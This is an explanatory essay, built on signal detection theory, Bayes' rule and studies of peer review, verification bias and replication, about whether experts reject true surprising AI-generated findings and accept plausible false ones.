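# Do experts reject correct surprising AI findings and accept plausible wrong ones?

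## What it means to reject a true surprise or accept a plausible error

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many hypotheses, diagnoses, predictions, statistical patterns and proofs, and people decide which of them to believe or test. An AI finding is any of these outputs presented to people as true or worth testing. There are usually more findings than experts can test, so they have to choose among them. An expert may reject a finding that is true but surprising, or accept one that is false but plausible. It is hard to establish how often either error happens, because a study would have to measure how surprising each finding was, whether it was true and whether the expert accepted it, and few studies measure all three.

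Scientists report a shortage of tests. In a 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved toward later stages such as physical experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026). *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the survey team's paper, also found that scientists spent a good deal of time checking AI output and leaned toward safer questions. The respondents came from online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented. A longer backlog also doesn't show that any of the untested hypotheses are good.

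An expert's choice of which AI findings to pursue matters more when findings are hard to test. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can often check a candidate in mathematics or program search at almost no cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Experts don't need to guess which surprising findings are true when checking is easy, but when a test takes months, their guesses determine what the laboratory tests and therefore what it can learn.

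Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring. The comparison covers only five drugs, and the account comes from the company that makes the agent. Peltz did test the agent's picks, but the account doesn't include how likely he thought they were to work, so we can't tell whether they surprised him.

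### Truth, surprise and acceptance

Whether a finding is true doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A finding is surprising if the expert gave it a low probability before seeing the evidence, so the same result may surprise a chemist but not a physicist. It is plausible if it fits what the expert already believes. Probability is continuous, but cases are simplest to sort if every finding is treated as either plausible or surprising. An expert accepts a finding by believing it or, more often in science, by choosing to test it.

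People confuse these properties because nobody can check whether a machine's hypothesis is correct when it is first proposed, so a panel rates its novelty and plausibility instead. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, separates "novelty-as-judged", which a panel can rate, from "novelty-as-valid", which applies only to ideas that turn out to be new and true after testing. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) notes that plausibility, novelty, feasibility and expected information value may each favour a different hypothesis.

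Three yes-or-no properties give eight cases. The last column shows the number of findings in each case for an invented example, explained below.

| Is it true? | How does it look to the expert? | What does the expert do? | Result | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Plausible | Accepts | Correct acceptance | 270 |
| True | Plausible | Rejects | False rejection of an expected truth | 30 |
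| True | Surprising | Accepts | Correct acceptance of a surprise | 15 |
| **True** | **Surprising** | **Rejects** | **False rejection of a true surprise** | **35** |
| **False** | **Plausible** | **Accepts** | **False acceptance of a plausible error** | **100** |
| False | Plausible | Rejects | Correct rejection | 100 |
| False | Surprising | Accepts | False acceptance of a surprising error | 18 |
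| False | Surprising | Rejects | Correct rejection | 432 |

The question concerns the two cases in bold, and the others serve as comparisons. An expert who rejects half of all true findings, whether surprising or expected, is a poor judge but is not biased against surprising ones. To show that bias, a study has to find that experts reject true surprises more often than true findings they expected.

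Much of the evidence fills in only part of a row. OSVERIFY, the checking system in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. So errors do survive into finished papers, but the checks that missed them were done by models, and we don't know how plausible the faulty steps would have looked to a human expert.

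### Four terms for describing a judge

Signal detection theory is the standard tool for describing how someone makes a yes-or-no decision on uncertain evidence. In this model, the expert privately scores each finding on how good it looks and accepts everything above some cut-off. True findings tend to score higher than false ones, but the two groups overlap.

Discrimination is how far apart the two groups of scores lie. The acceptance threshold is where the expert puts the cut-off. Researchers estimate both from two observable rates: the hit rate H, the share of true findings the expert accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of false findings the expert accepts. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

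d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the expert tells true findings from false ones, and a d′ of zero means the expert is guessing. c measures the expert's threshold for accepting a finding, and a positive c means the expert is strict. The formulas assume that the scores of true and false findings are equally spread out.

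The ability to tell true findings from errors (d′) and the threshold for accepting a finding can change separately. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after a short training in telling AI-generated images from real ones, while their threshold showed no significant shift. Telling experts to "be more sceptical" would instead raise their threshold without improving their discrimination, so they would reject more errors but also more true findings.

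*Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts hits and false alarms in the same way for people who receive advice from a machine. A hit is accepting correct advice, and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. Both rates cover only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first decision. Such disagreement is a rough proxy for surprise, because a doctor who leaned 55 to 45 toward pneumonia would disagree with a machine that rules it out but would not be very surprised.

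The base rate is the share of findings of a given kind that are true. It describes the findings rather than the judge, so even a good judge will accept many errors if enough of the findings are false. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula that shows how the best threshold for accepting a finding depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of mistake is. Whether experts are right to set a stricter threshold for surprising findings is a separate question.

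A judge is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match outcomes, so that about 70% of the claims she calls 70% likely prove true. Programs can be well calibrated too. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, and researchers value it partly because those scores help them know when to use another method. Google DeepMind says it is still an unsolved problem to get that sort of calibration from AI agents in more open-ended scientific reasoning. Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. If 35% of the claims in a batch are true and a judge assigns 35% to every one, she is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped the laboratory choose among them.

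### Surprise at the content and distrust of the source

An expert may also reject an AI finding because a machine produced it, regardless of what it claims. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the result was published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, and the explanation it ranked first was his own. The explanation can't have surprised him, since he already believed it, but he was surprised that a machine had come up with it, and his first thought was that his computer had been compromised.

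Researchers measure distrust of a source by keeping the content fixed and changing the label. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice lower under the AI label, and this drop was about half as large as the drop for wrong advice. The label did not significantly affect the ratings of the other physicians, who had less expertise in X-rays. It also did not significantly change the accuracy of the final diagnoses in either group.

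People don't always rate advice lower when it is labelled as coming from AI. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later X-ray experiment in which all the advice was correct, physicians rated it higher under the AI label. A meta-analysis of 163 studies, summarised in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), offers one way to reconcile such results. It found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. Beliefs about capability may have little effect on behaviour, though. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who thought the average human outperforms the AI departed from its scores only slightly more than others did (correlation 0.18).

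Researchers can also hide the source from reviewers. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had four senior researchers score 32 one-page project plans without being told who wrote them. The AI-written plans averaged 3.51 out of 5 and the human ones 3.52. The reviewers still correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones, so distrust of AI could have lowered its scores, but the averages show no sign that it did. In a larger experiment on abstracts for an imaginary conference, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, likewise found that blinded reviewers' decisions did not depend on whether the original text came from a person or a model. Both studies are about the quality of plans and prose, and neither measures truth or surprise.

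If a machine contradicts something an expert is sure of, she may conclude that it is unreliable and discount its later advice. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested for this among people who were at least 90% sure of an answer and barely changed it when the AI disagreed. On the next task, they shifted slightly less toward the AI's recommendation. With controls for the person, the round and the advice, the drop was 0.007 on a probability scale, and only one of three measures reached statistical significance. The effect is therefore close to zero, at least from one task to the next.

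Experts may reject an AI finding because it is surprising or because it is labeled as AI, and a count of rejections mixes the two causes. Only a study that varies or hides the AI label, or compares surprising with expected findings from the same machine, can separate them.

### One thousand invented findings

As a made-up example, suppose a machine produces 1,000 findings, 500 that an expert would have expected and 500 that surprise her. Of the expected findings, 300 are true, compared with only 50 of the surprising ones. She accepts 90% of the true expected findings and 50% of the false ones, but only 30% of the true surprising findings and 4% of the false ones. Because the same machine produced all the findings, distrust of machines can't explain why she is stricter with the surprising ones.

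| | Expected | Surprising | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True findings | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| True findings accepted | 270 (90%) | 15 (30%) | 285 (81%) |
| False findings accepted | 100 (50%) | 18 (4%) | 118 (18%) |
| Accepted findings that are true | 270 of 370 (73%) | 15 of 33 (45%) | 285 of 403 (71%) |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| Threshold, c | −0.64 | 1.14 | 0.01 |

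The expert in this example rejects 35 of the 50 true surprising findings and accepts 100 plausible errors, so both complaints about experts hold. But although she examined the surprising findings much more severely, only 45% of those she accepted are true, compared with 73% of the expected findings she accepted. The difference comes from the base rates, since only one in ten surprising findings was true to begin with, compared with six in ten expected ones.

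She tells true findings from false ones about equally well in both groups, as measured by d′. For the expected findings, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.50), or 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For the surprising ones, it is z(0.30) − z(0.04), or −0.52 + 1.75 = 1.23. But she applies a stricter threshold to the surprising findings. If she relaxed it until she accepted half of the false ones, as she does with expected findings, and her discrimination stayed the same, she would accept about 44 of the 50 true surprises instead of 15. She would also accept 225 false ones instead of 18.

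The right-hand column pools the same decisions, giving a d′ of 1.80 and a threshold almost exactly in the middle. The pooled d′ is higher than either of the separate ones because familiarity is a fairly good clue to truth across all the findings. A study that didn't record which findings were surprising would therefore report that the expert distinguished true from false findings well and with little bias, and would miss that the expert rejected 70% of the true surprises.

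### Why false rejections leave little trace

In the example, the truth about all 1,000 findings is known. A real laboratory would test only the 403 that the expert accepted, confirming 285 and refuting 118. The 65 true findings she rejected, 35 of them surprising, would go untested, so the laboratory would have no record of those mistakes. More than half of the accepted surprises would fail, against about a quarter of the accepted expected findings. An expert who learned from these results would probably become stricter about surprises, and she could not tell from them if she had become too strict.

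In medical statistics, verification bias occurs when the people who get the definitive test are mainly those flagged by a first test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if doctors confirm only positive results, they miss the false negatives, and the first test seems to catch a larger share of cases than it does.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. It looks normal in 400, of whom 40 have a biopsy and 5 have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. If those patients were typical of their groups, about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans had cancer, so the scan caught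 roughly 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The problem has been common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it in 54% of 112 studies, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. It also affects studies of human judgment. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reports that two early validation studies of police officers' ability to recognise drug impairment ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' evaluation. The studies therefore could not count the people whom officers had wrongly passed as sober.

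The remedy is to test a random sample of the findings the expert rejected. Peltz's liver experiment did something similar on a tiny scale, since the laboratory tested the machine's picks alongside his own. A serious version needs more tests than most laboratories would want to run on ideas their own expert has rejected. In the invented example, the expert rejects 467 surprising findings, of which 35, or 7.5%, are true. A random sample of 20 would contain 1.5 true findings on average, and about one in five such samples would contain none.

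## The view that experts judge findings by their fit with existing beliefs

Experts may judge whether a finding is true by whether it agrees with what they already believe. This would explain why the expert in the invented example rejected most of the true surprises and still accepted many plausible errors. Being too strict or too lenient would explain only one of those mistakes. Psychologists call judging findings by their fit with existing beliefs confirmation bias, and they were measuring it in scientists decades before experts had AI findings to judge.

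### The argument

1. Before a test, an expert cannot observe whether a finding is true, so she judges it by indirect signs. (Empirical)
2. Agreement with her beliefs is one of those signs, and it raises her opinion of a finding even when the evidence stays the same. (Empirical)
3. Her beliefs are wrong or incomplete in places, so some true findings contradict them and some false ones agree with them. (Empirical)
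4. She gives agreement more weight than it deserves as a clue to truth. (Empirical)
5. A judge who leans too hard on an imperfect clue will reject some truths and accept some errors that she would otherwise have got right. (Logical)

If all five hold, experts reject true surprises and accept plausible errors for the same reason.

People disagree about whether a finding's fit with their beliefs sways experts when the evidence is the same, and whether it sways them too much. Hardly anyone disputes that reviewers work from indirect signs, and no one thinks experts' beliefs are complete. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of 52 experiments on peer review, Boudreau (2026) notes that reviewers look at a work's methods, argument and consistency with existing knowledge rather than repeating the work.

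A simple formula shows why these need separate evidence. Suppose an expert accepts a finding when

e + w·f > t

where e is how strong the evidence looks to her, f is how well the finding fits her beliefs, t is a fixed bar and w is the weight she gives to fit. Moving a term across gives e > t − w·f, so she demands less evidence for a finding that fits well. The expert in the invented example behaved this way. But an ideal judge would also give fit some weight if familiar claims were true more often than surprising ones. An experiment can therefore show that w is above zero without showing that it is too large, and most of the experiments below do only that.

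### The same methods with different results

The most direct test is to keep a study's methods fixed, change its result, and see whether experts' opinion of the methods changes too.

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler tested 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences and then surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups judged research reports to be of higher quality when the results agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, this effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs. It was also larger for general judgements, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. The experiments did not test whether the scientists were wrong about which results were true.

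Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, had run a similar test on journal referees. He asked 75 guest reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology to review a short paper about an experiment he had made up. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, which behaviourists of the time mostly denied. Every referee read the same introduction and methods. In one version of the results, the rewarded children stayed the most interested. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on two curves so that the rewarded children came out least interested. Of three further groups, two received mixed results, each with a different discussion, and one received no results. He received 67 reviews and scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

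| Version of the paper | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Referees who reported a slip in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results agree with behaviourism | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradict it | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, discussion agrees | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, discussion contradicts | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

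The last column concerns a mistake that Mahoney accidentally left in the methods, which described eight children divided into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 referees who read agreeable results mentioned it, compared with 10 of the 14 who read contrary results. This is the best evidence in the study that one habit produces both errors, because most of the referees who liked the result also didn't report a real mistake. They may still have noticed it, though. Boudreau points out, about a later study with planted errors, that the number of errors referees write down is only a lower bound on the number they noticed.

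Mixed results are harder for the belief-fit view to explain. If referees judged findings by their fit with existing beliefs, they should have rated mixed results between those that supported their beliefs and those that contradicted them, but they gave mixed results the lowest recommendations of all.

The study is also very small. Boudreau objects that with so few referees per version, a chance imbalance in which referees read which version could have produced the differences. The referees barely agreed with one another even when they read the same version. Mahoney's printed confidence intervals don't help, because he centred them on the t statistics instead of the differences. Judging by his other figures, the true gap in methods ratings, which he measured at 1.8 points, could be anything from barely above zero to about 3.5. He also inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed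 for instead of asking them, so some may have welcomed the "contrary" result.

Emerson and colleagues later ran a larger trial, summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They gave 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals a paper that reported either a positive finding or no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, gave the identical methods higher scores and found fewer errors. Mahoney had found the same pattern with about a third as many reviewers. But a positive result isn't necessarily the one a surgeon expects, so the reviewers may simply prefer papers that find something. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Discover magazine reports that a later experiment with dummy submissions, which was preregistered (its plan was fixed in advance), found smaller effects than most earlier ones.

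In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked 94 participants to predict a study's outcome before giving them the report. Participants whose prediction came true rated the methods more highly and the findings as more important and more interesting. The experiment measured something close to surprise, but again did not test whether the readers' judgements were correct.

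### Novel proposals

Grant reviewers judge untested ideas, which makes their work closer to choosing among AI hypotheses. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues arranged a competition for research ideas on hormone-related disease at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, for 2,130 evaluations in total, and hid the applicants' names. The researchers scored each idea's likely impact from 1 to 10.

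To measure novelty, a librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then ranked the proposals by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Going from the least to the most novel proposal was associated with a drop of 2.67 points in score (standard error 0.64), which is large given the average score of 5.7. This estimate comes from the 689 evaluator-proposal pairs for which the team had full data on the applicants. But scores rose with novelty at the low end, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, so a straight line fits the pattern poorly.

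Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were, so those with unusual keywords may have been worse in ways the controls missed. They concede that novel ideas may have lower expected results, since nobody observed the proposals' true quality. They reply that if the novel ideas were riskier, their scores should have varied more, and they didn't. But evaluators might all doubt that a risky idea will work, in which case their scores would be similar no matter how widely the results varied.

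A proposal can also be novel without being surprising. For example, a plan to try a familiar diabetes drug on a rare tumour could contain a new keyword pair and still strike an evaluator as likely to work. In the experiment's other main result, evaluators scored the proposals closest to their own research about one point lower than the most distant ones, and because assignment was random, this effect is causal. If proposals closer to an evaluator's field fit her beliefs better, she should have scored them higher. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists gave lower scores because they see more of the flaws.

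### Rejected papers that did well

If experts mistake unfamiliar work for bad work, some of what they reject should later succeed. Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals accepted 62, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* (2014). They had rejected the 14 most cited of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published. Editors rejected 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

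The journals accepted only about 8% of the 808, so random selection at that rate would have picked about one of the top 14 on average, and none of them roughly a third of the time. Editors also rejected more than 70% of all the manuscripts without review, so rejecting 12 of the top 14 that way isn't far from their normal practice. The result does show that the journals were not especially good at recognizing the most influential papers, but it is weak evidence that they were biased against them.

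Across the whole sample, the manuscripts that reviewers scored lower later received fewer citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports a similar pattern in ecology journals, where rejected manuscripts gained about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. But citations are a poor measure of truth, because scientists cite useful methods heavily and cite wrong papers to refute them. An editor may also reject an excellent paper because it falls outside the journal's subject.

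The best-known evidence for the belief-fit view is anecdotal. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Geologists resisted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades. Such cases show that experts sometimes reject correct findings that surprise them, but we can't use them to estimate how often, because people remember a rejected idea mainly when it turns out to be right. We would also need to count the forgotten ideas that experts were right to reject and the surprising ideas they accepted at once.

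### Novel papers at 49 journals

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, found that journals favoured novel papers rather than penalising them. They analysed 27,323 submissions to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals, and called a paper novel if it cited pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32%. At *Cell*, the gap in editors' final decisions was 18.1 points even among papers that reviewers had liked equally. Overall, reviewers showed little preference for or against novel papers.

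The same data also give the belief-fit view some support. The team measured how conventional most of each paper's references were, and journals accepted the most conventional fifth of papers 19.9 percentage points more often than the least conventional fifth. *Cell* was an exception and favoured unconventional papers. A paper can score high on both measures if most of its references are standard and a few are unusual, and such papers generally did best. Journals may welcome something unusual in a paper as long as the rest is familiar.

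The missing papers are a bigger concern. The team could measure novelty only for manuscripts that were eventually published, which leaves out about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions. If the most unusual papers are the least likely to be published after a rejection, the results overstate how readily journals accept novel work. The team got similar results when it checked a subset of *Cell* submissions using the original manuscripts, but those papers had also been published. Unusual pairs of references are also a poor measure of how surprising a claim is, since a paper can cite ecology alongside materials science and still reach the conclusion everyone expected.

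Studies of published papers have mixed results. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's *Bias against Novelty in Science* found that novel papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals than expected and take longer to gain recognition. Yang and Zhang's *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) compared 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with their reviews. Highly novel papers got more favourable reviews when their authors promoted them more strongly, so reviewers may need help to see the value of an unfamiliar idea. But every paper in the sample had been accepted, so the study can't show whether novel papers get rejected when their authors promote them modestly.

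Reviewers' novelty ratings are also an imperfect measure of surprise. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that papers citing more recent work received higher ratings for empirical novelty. A reviewer who gives a high rating may therefore mean only that the paper is up to date.

Even unbiased evaluators may turn down surprising proposals and welcome surprising papers. Teplitskiy and colleagues point to a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which evaluators value ideas that change their minds, which requires that they doubt those ideas at first. A grant applicant has only the idea, so the doubt remains, whereas a finished paper also has results that can overcome it. If so, the penalty that Boudreau's team found and the premium at the 49 journals are compatible.

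### What the view predicts for AI findings

If experts judge findings by their fit with existing beliefs, they should accept AI findings that agree with their beliefs more often than equally accurate ones that don't. Two experts with opposite beliefs should choose different findings from the same batch. They should also overlook more mistakes in the reasoning behind a finding when they like its conclusion, as Mahoney's referees seem to have done. The effect should be strongest for bare hypotheses and weakest for proofs that a computer can check. Neurologists' ratings of machine-learned rules and scientists' preference for hypotheses like their own provide evidence on some of these predictions.

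A proper test would start with AI findings whose truth the researchers already know. Each expert would estimate how likely each claim is before seeing any evidence. The researchers would then choose a batch for her in which the expected and surprising findings are true equally often and have equally strong evidence, and they would tell her this. Within that batch, a finding's fit with her beliefs would not help her tell whether it is true, so an ideal judge would ignore it. If she still preferred the expected findings, she would be giving fit too much weight, a premise the older experiments did not test.

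## The view that experts are right to doubt surprising findings

An expert who doubts surprising findings more than familiar ones may have good reason to. Experts know a good deal about their fields, so findings that surprise them are probably true less often than findings they expect, except in sets that researchers have deliberately balanced. If so, an expert should demand more evidence for a surprising finding. She will reject some true findings as a result, but on this view she will avoid a larger number of errors.

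### Bayes' rule

The argument rests on Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for changing a belief in the light of evidence. Let T mean that a finding is true, F that it is false, and E the evidence for it. Then

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E)

where P(T | E) is the probability that the finding is true given the evidence. Dividing one line by the other cancels P(E):

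P(T | E) / P(F | E) = [P(E | T) / P(E | F)] × [P(T) / P(F)]

The prior odds are the odds that the finding is true before anyone sees the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the finding is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the odds that the finding is true after seeing the evidence.

An expert can consistently believe one claim and doubt another on identical evidence if the first was more probable beforehand. Suppose an analysis reports an effect 80% of the time when the effect is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, so a positive report has a likelihood ratio of 8. If a claim has a prior probability of 60%, the report raises its odds from 3:2 to 12:1, a probability of about 92%. If the prior is 2%, the same report raises the odds from 1:49 to 8:49, a probability of about 14%.

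| Prior probability | After one positive report | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 88% | 98% |
| 2% | 14% | 57% | 91% |

The claim that started at 2% needs three independent positive reports to become about as probable as the 60% claim became after one. Running the same model on the same data three times would repeat the model's mistakes and add almost no evidence.

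### Where the acceptance threshold should be

To decide whether to accept a finding, an expert also has to weigh the costs of the two mistakes. Accepting is the better choice when

P(T | E) × cost of a false rejection > P(F | E) × cost of a false acceptance

Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the evidence she should demand:

likelihood ratio > [P(F) / P(T)] × [cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection]

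Among the 1,000 invented findings, 450 of the surprising ones were false and 50 were true. If accepting a false finding is as bad as rejecting a true one, the expert should accept a surprising finding only when its likelihood ratio is above 450/50, or 9. Of the expected findings, 200 were false and 300 were true, so the threshold for them is 200/300, or about 0.67. She should therefore accept an expected finding even when the evidence leans slightly against it.

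We can calculate her actual thresholds from her d′ and c if we assume that the scores of true and false findings follow bell curves of equal width. The likelihood ratio at her cut-off is then e^(d′ × c), which is about 4 for surprising findings and 0.44 for expected ones. If the scores of true surprises were more spread out than those of false ones, the formula would not hold and the value of 4 would change.

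So this expert is still too lenient, even though she rejects 70% of true surprises. She makes 53 mistakes on the surprising findings, and would make only 50 if she rejected them all without reading them. With a threshold of 9, she would make about 48.

The verdict changes with the costs, though:

| Cost of missing a truth | Likelihood ratio to demand | True surprises accepted (of 50) | False surprises accepted (of 450) |
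|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a false acceptance | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2.2 times as much | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 10 times as much | 0.9 | 38 | 135 |

The middle row shows the expert's current standard. If missing a truth does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as accepting a false claim, she is too strict. A laboratory might miss a drug by rejecting a true hypothesis but loses only one test by accepting a false one, so the ratio could easily be higher. It may be higher still in safety work, where the missed truth could be a warning.

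The odds that a finding is true are 3 to 2 among expected findings and 1 to 9 among surprising ones, which is 13.5 times lower. If each kind of error is as harmful in one group as in the other, the expert's threshold should be 13.5 times higher for surprising findings, however harmful the errors are. It is only about nine times higher, so she adjusts too little for the difference between the groups.

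Taking logarithms turns the rule above into the formula from the belief-fit view, e + w·f > t, where e is the log of the likelihood ratio and f is the log of the prior odds. The weight w that an ideal judge would put on fit is exactly 1. The expert in the example has a w of about 0.85. So a study shows a bias against surprises only if it finds a w above 1.

### Distrust of a source that reports surprises

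An implausible report is also evidence that its source may be unreliable. If a thermometer reads 60°C in a living room, most people conclude that it is broken.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015), in *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe a simple model of this by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect flips a coin. Let r be the listener's probability that the source is reliable, and h her prior probability for the claim. Once the source asserts the claim, her trust becomes

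r·h / [r·h + ½(1 − r)]

In this model, r is an expert's initial trust in a source, and h is the probability she gives a claim before the source asserts it. Hearing the assertion raises her trust above r if h is above one half, and lowers it if h is below one half. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the source is reliable. If it asserts a claim she thought 60% likely, her trust rises to 83% and her belief in the claim to 93%. If it asserts a claim she thought 2% likely, her trust drops to 14% and her belief in the claim rises to only 16%.

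Collins and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 131 people rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim from it, then rated the source again. An expected claim, such as that drinking hot and cold liquids helps a severe cough, raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points. An unexpected one, such as that valium helps, lowered them by an average of 1.14. In the other experiment, 91 people rated the claims instead. They found a claim less convincing after hearing it from a poor source, such as a used-car seller, than they had with no source. Some people may therefore take a distrusted machine's support for an idea as a reason to disbelieve it. But the participants were members of the public reading made-up scenarios, and the experiments didn't test whether changing their minds made them more accurate.

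The same reasoning partly justifies the response of the referees in Mahoney's experiment, who rated identical methods lower when the results contradicted behaviourism. A referee with good reason to think a result false also has reason to suspect that something went wrong in producing it. It would make sense to search that paper harder for mistakes, but this doesn't excuse missing a mistake in the version that supported behaviourism.

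An expert who doubts surprising findings may never find out that a source is better than she is. Suppose a machine is always right, and its first two reports are claims that she thought were each 2% likely. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, her trust in the machine falls from 80% to 14% after the first report and to 0.6% after the second. Her belief in the second claim rises only from 2% to 2.6%.

The expert can regain trust in the machine by testing its claims. If she tests the first claim and it proves true, her trust rises to 89%, and the machine's report alone would then raise her belief in the next claim with a 2% prior to 26%, or to 57% after three confirmed reports. But an expert who tests only plausible claims will never confirm the surprising ones. The model probably exaggerates how fast trust collapses, since it assumes that every source is either perfect or no better than a coin flip.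 Real people may also lose trust more slowly. In the experiment where an AI contradicted people who were at least 90% sure of their answer, they followed it almost as much on the next task.

### Whether surprising findings are false more often

The case for a stricter threshold depends on surprising findings being true less often. The best evidence comes from psychology, where the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Of the original studies, 97% reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Effects that raters scored as more surprising replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.24.

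That is a modest correlation. If half of the 100 studies had counted as surprising and half as expected, it would mean that about 25% of the surprising effects replicated, compared with about 48% of the expected ones. An expert facing those odds should demand a likelihood ratio nearly three times as high for a surprising finding as for an expected one, whereas the right factor in the invented example was 13.5.

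The true gap could be larger, because the ratings were rough and journals had presumably already rejected the wildest claims. It could also be smaller, because editors who like surprising results may have accepted them on weaker evidence, and some of the failures may reflect that rather than a low base rate. A failed replication also doesn't prove that an effect is false. The project measured surprise and, approximately, truth, but only for studies that journals had accepted, so it can't show how many true surprising findings they rejected.

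Later projects asked people to forecast replications, which comes closer to measuring plausibility. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues had researchers bet on 41 of the same replications, and the market prices predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time. From the prices, the team estimated that the typical hypothesis had only a 9% chance of being true before the original study. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Thirteen replicated, and researchers' forecasts again tracked the results.

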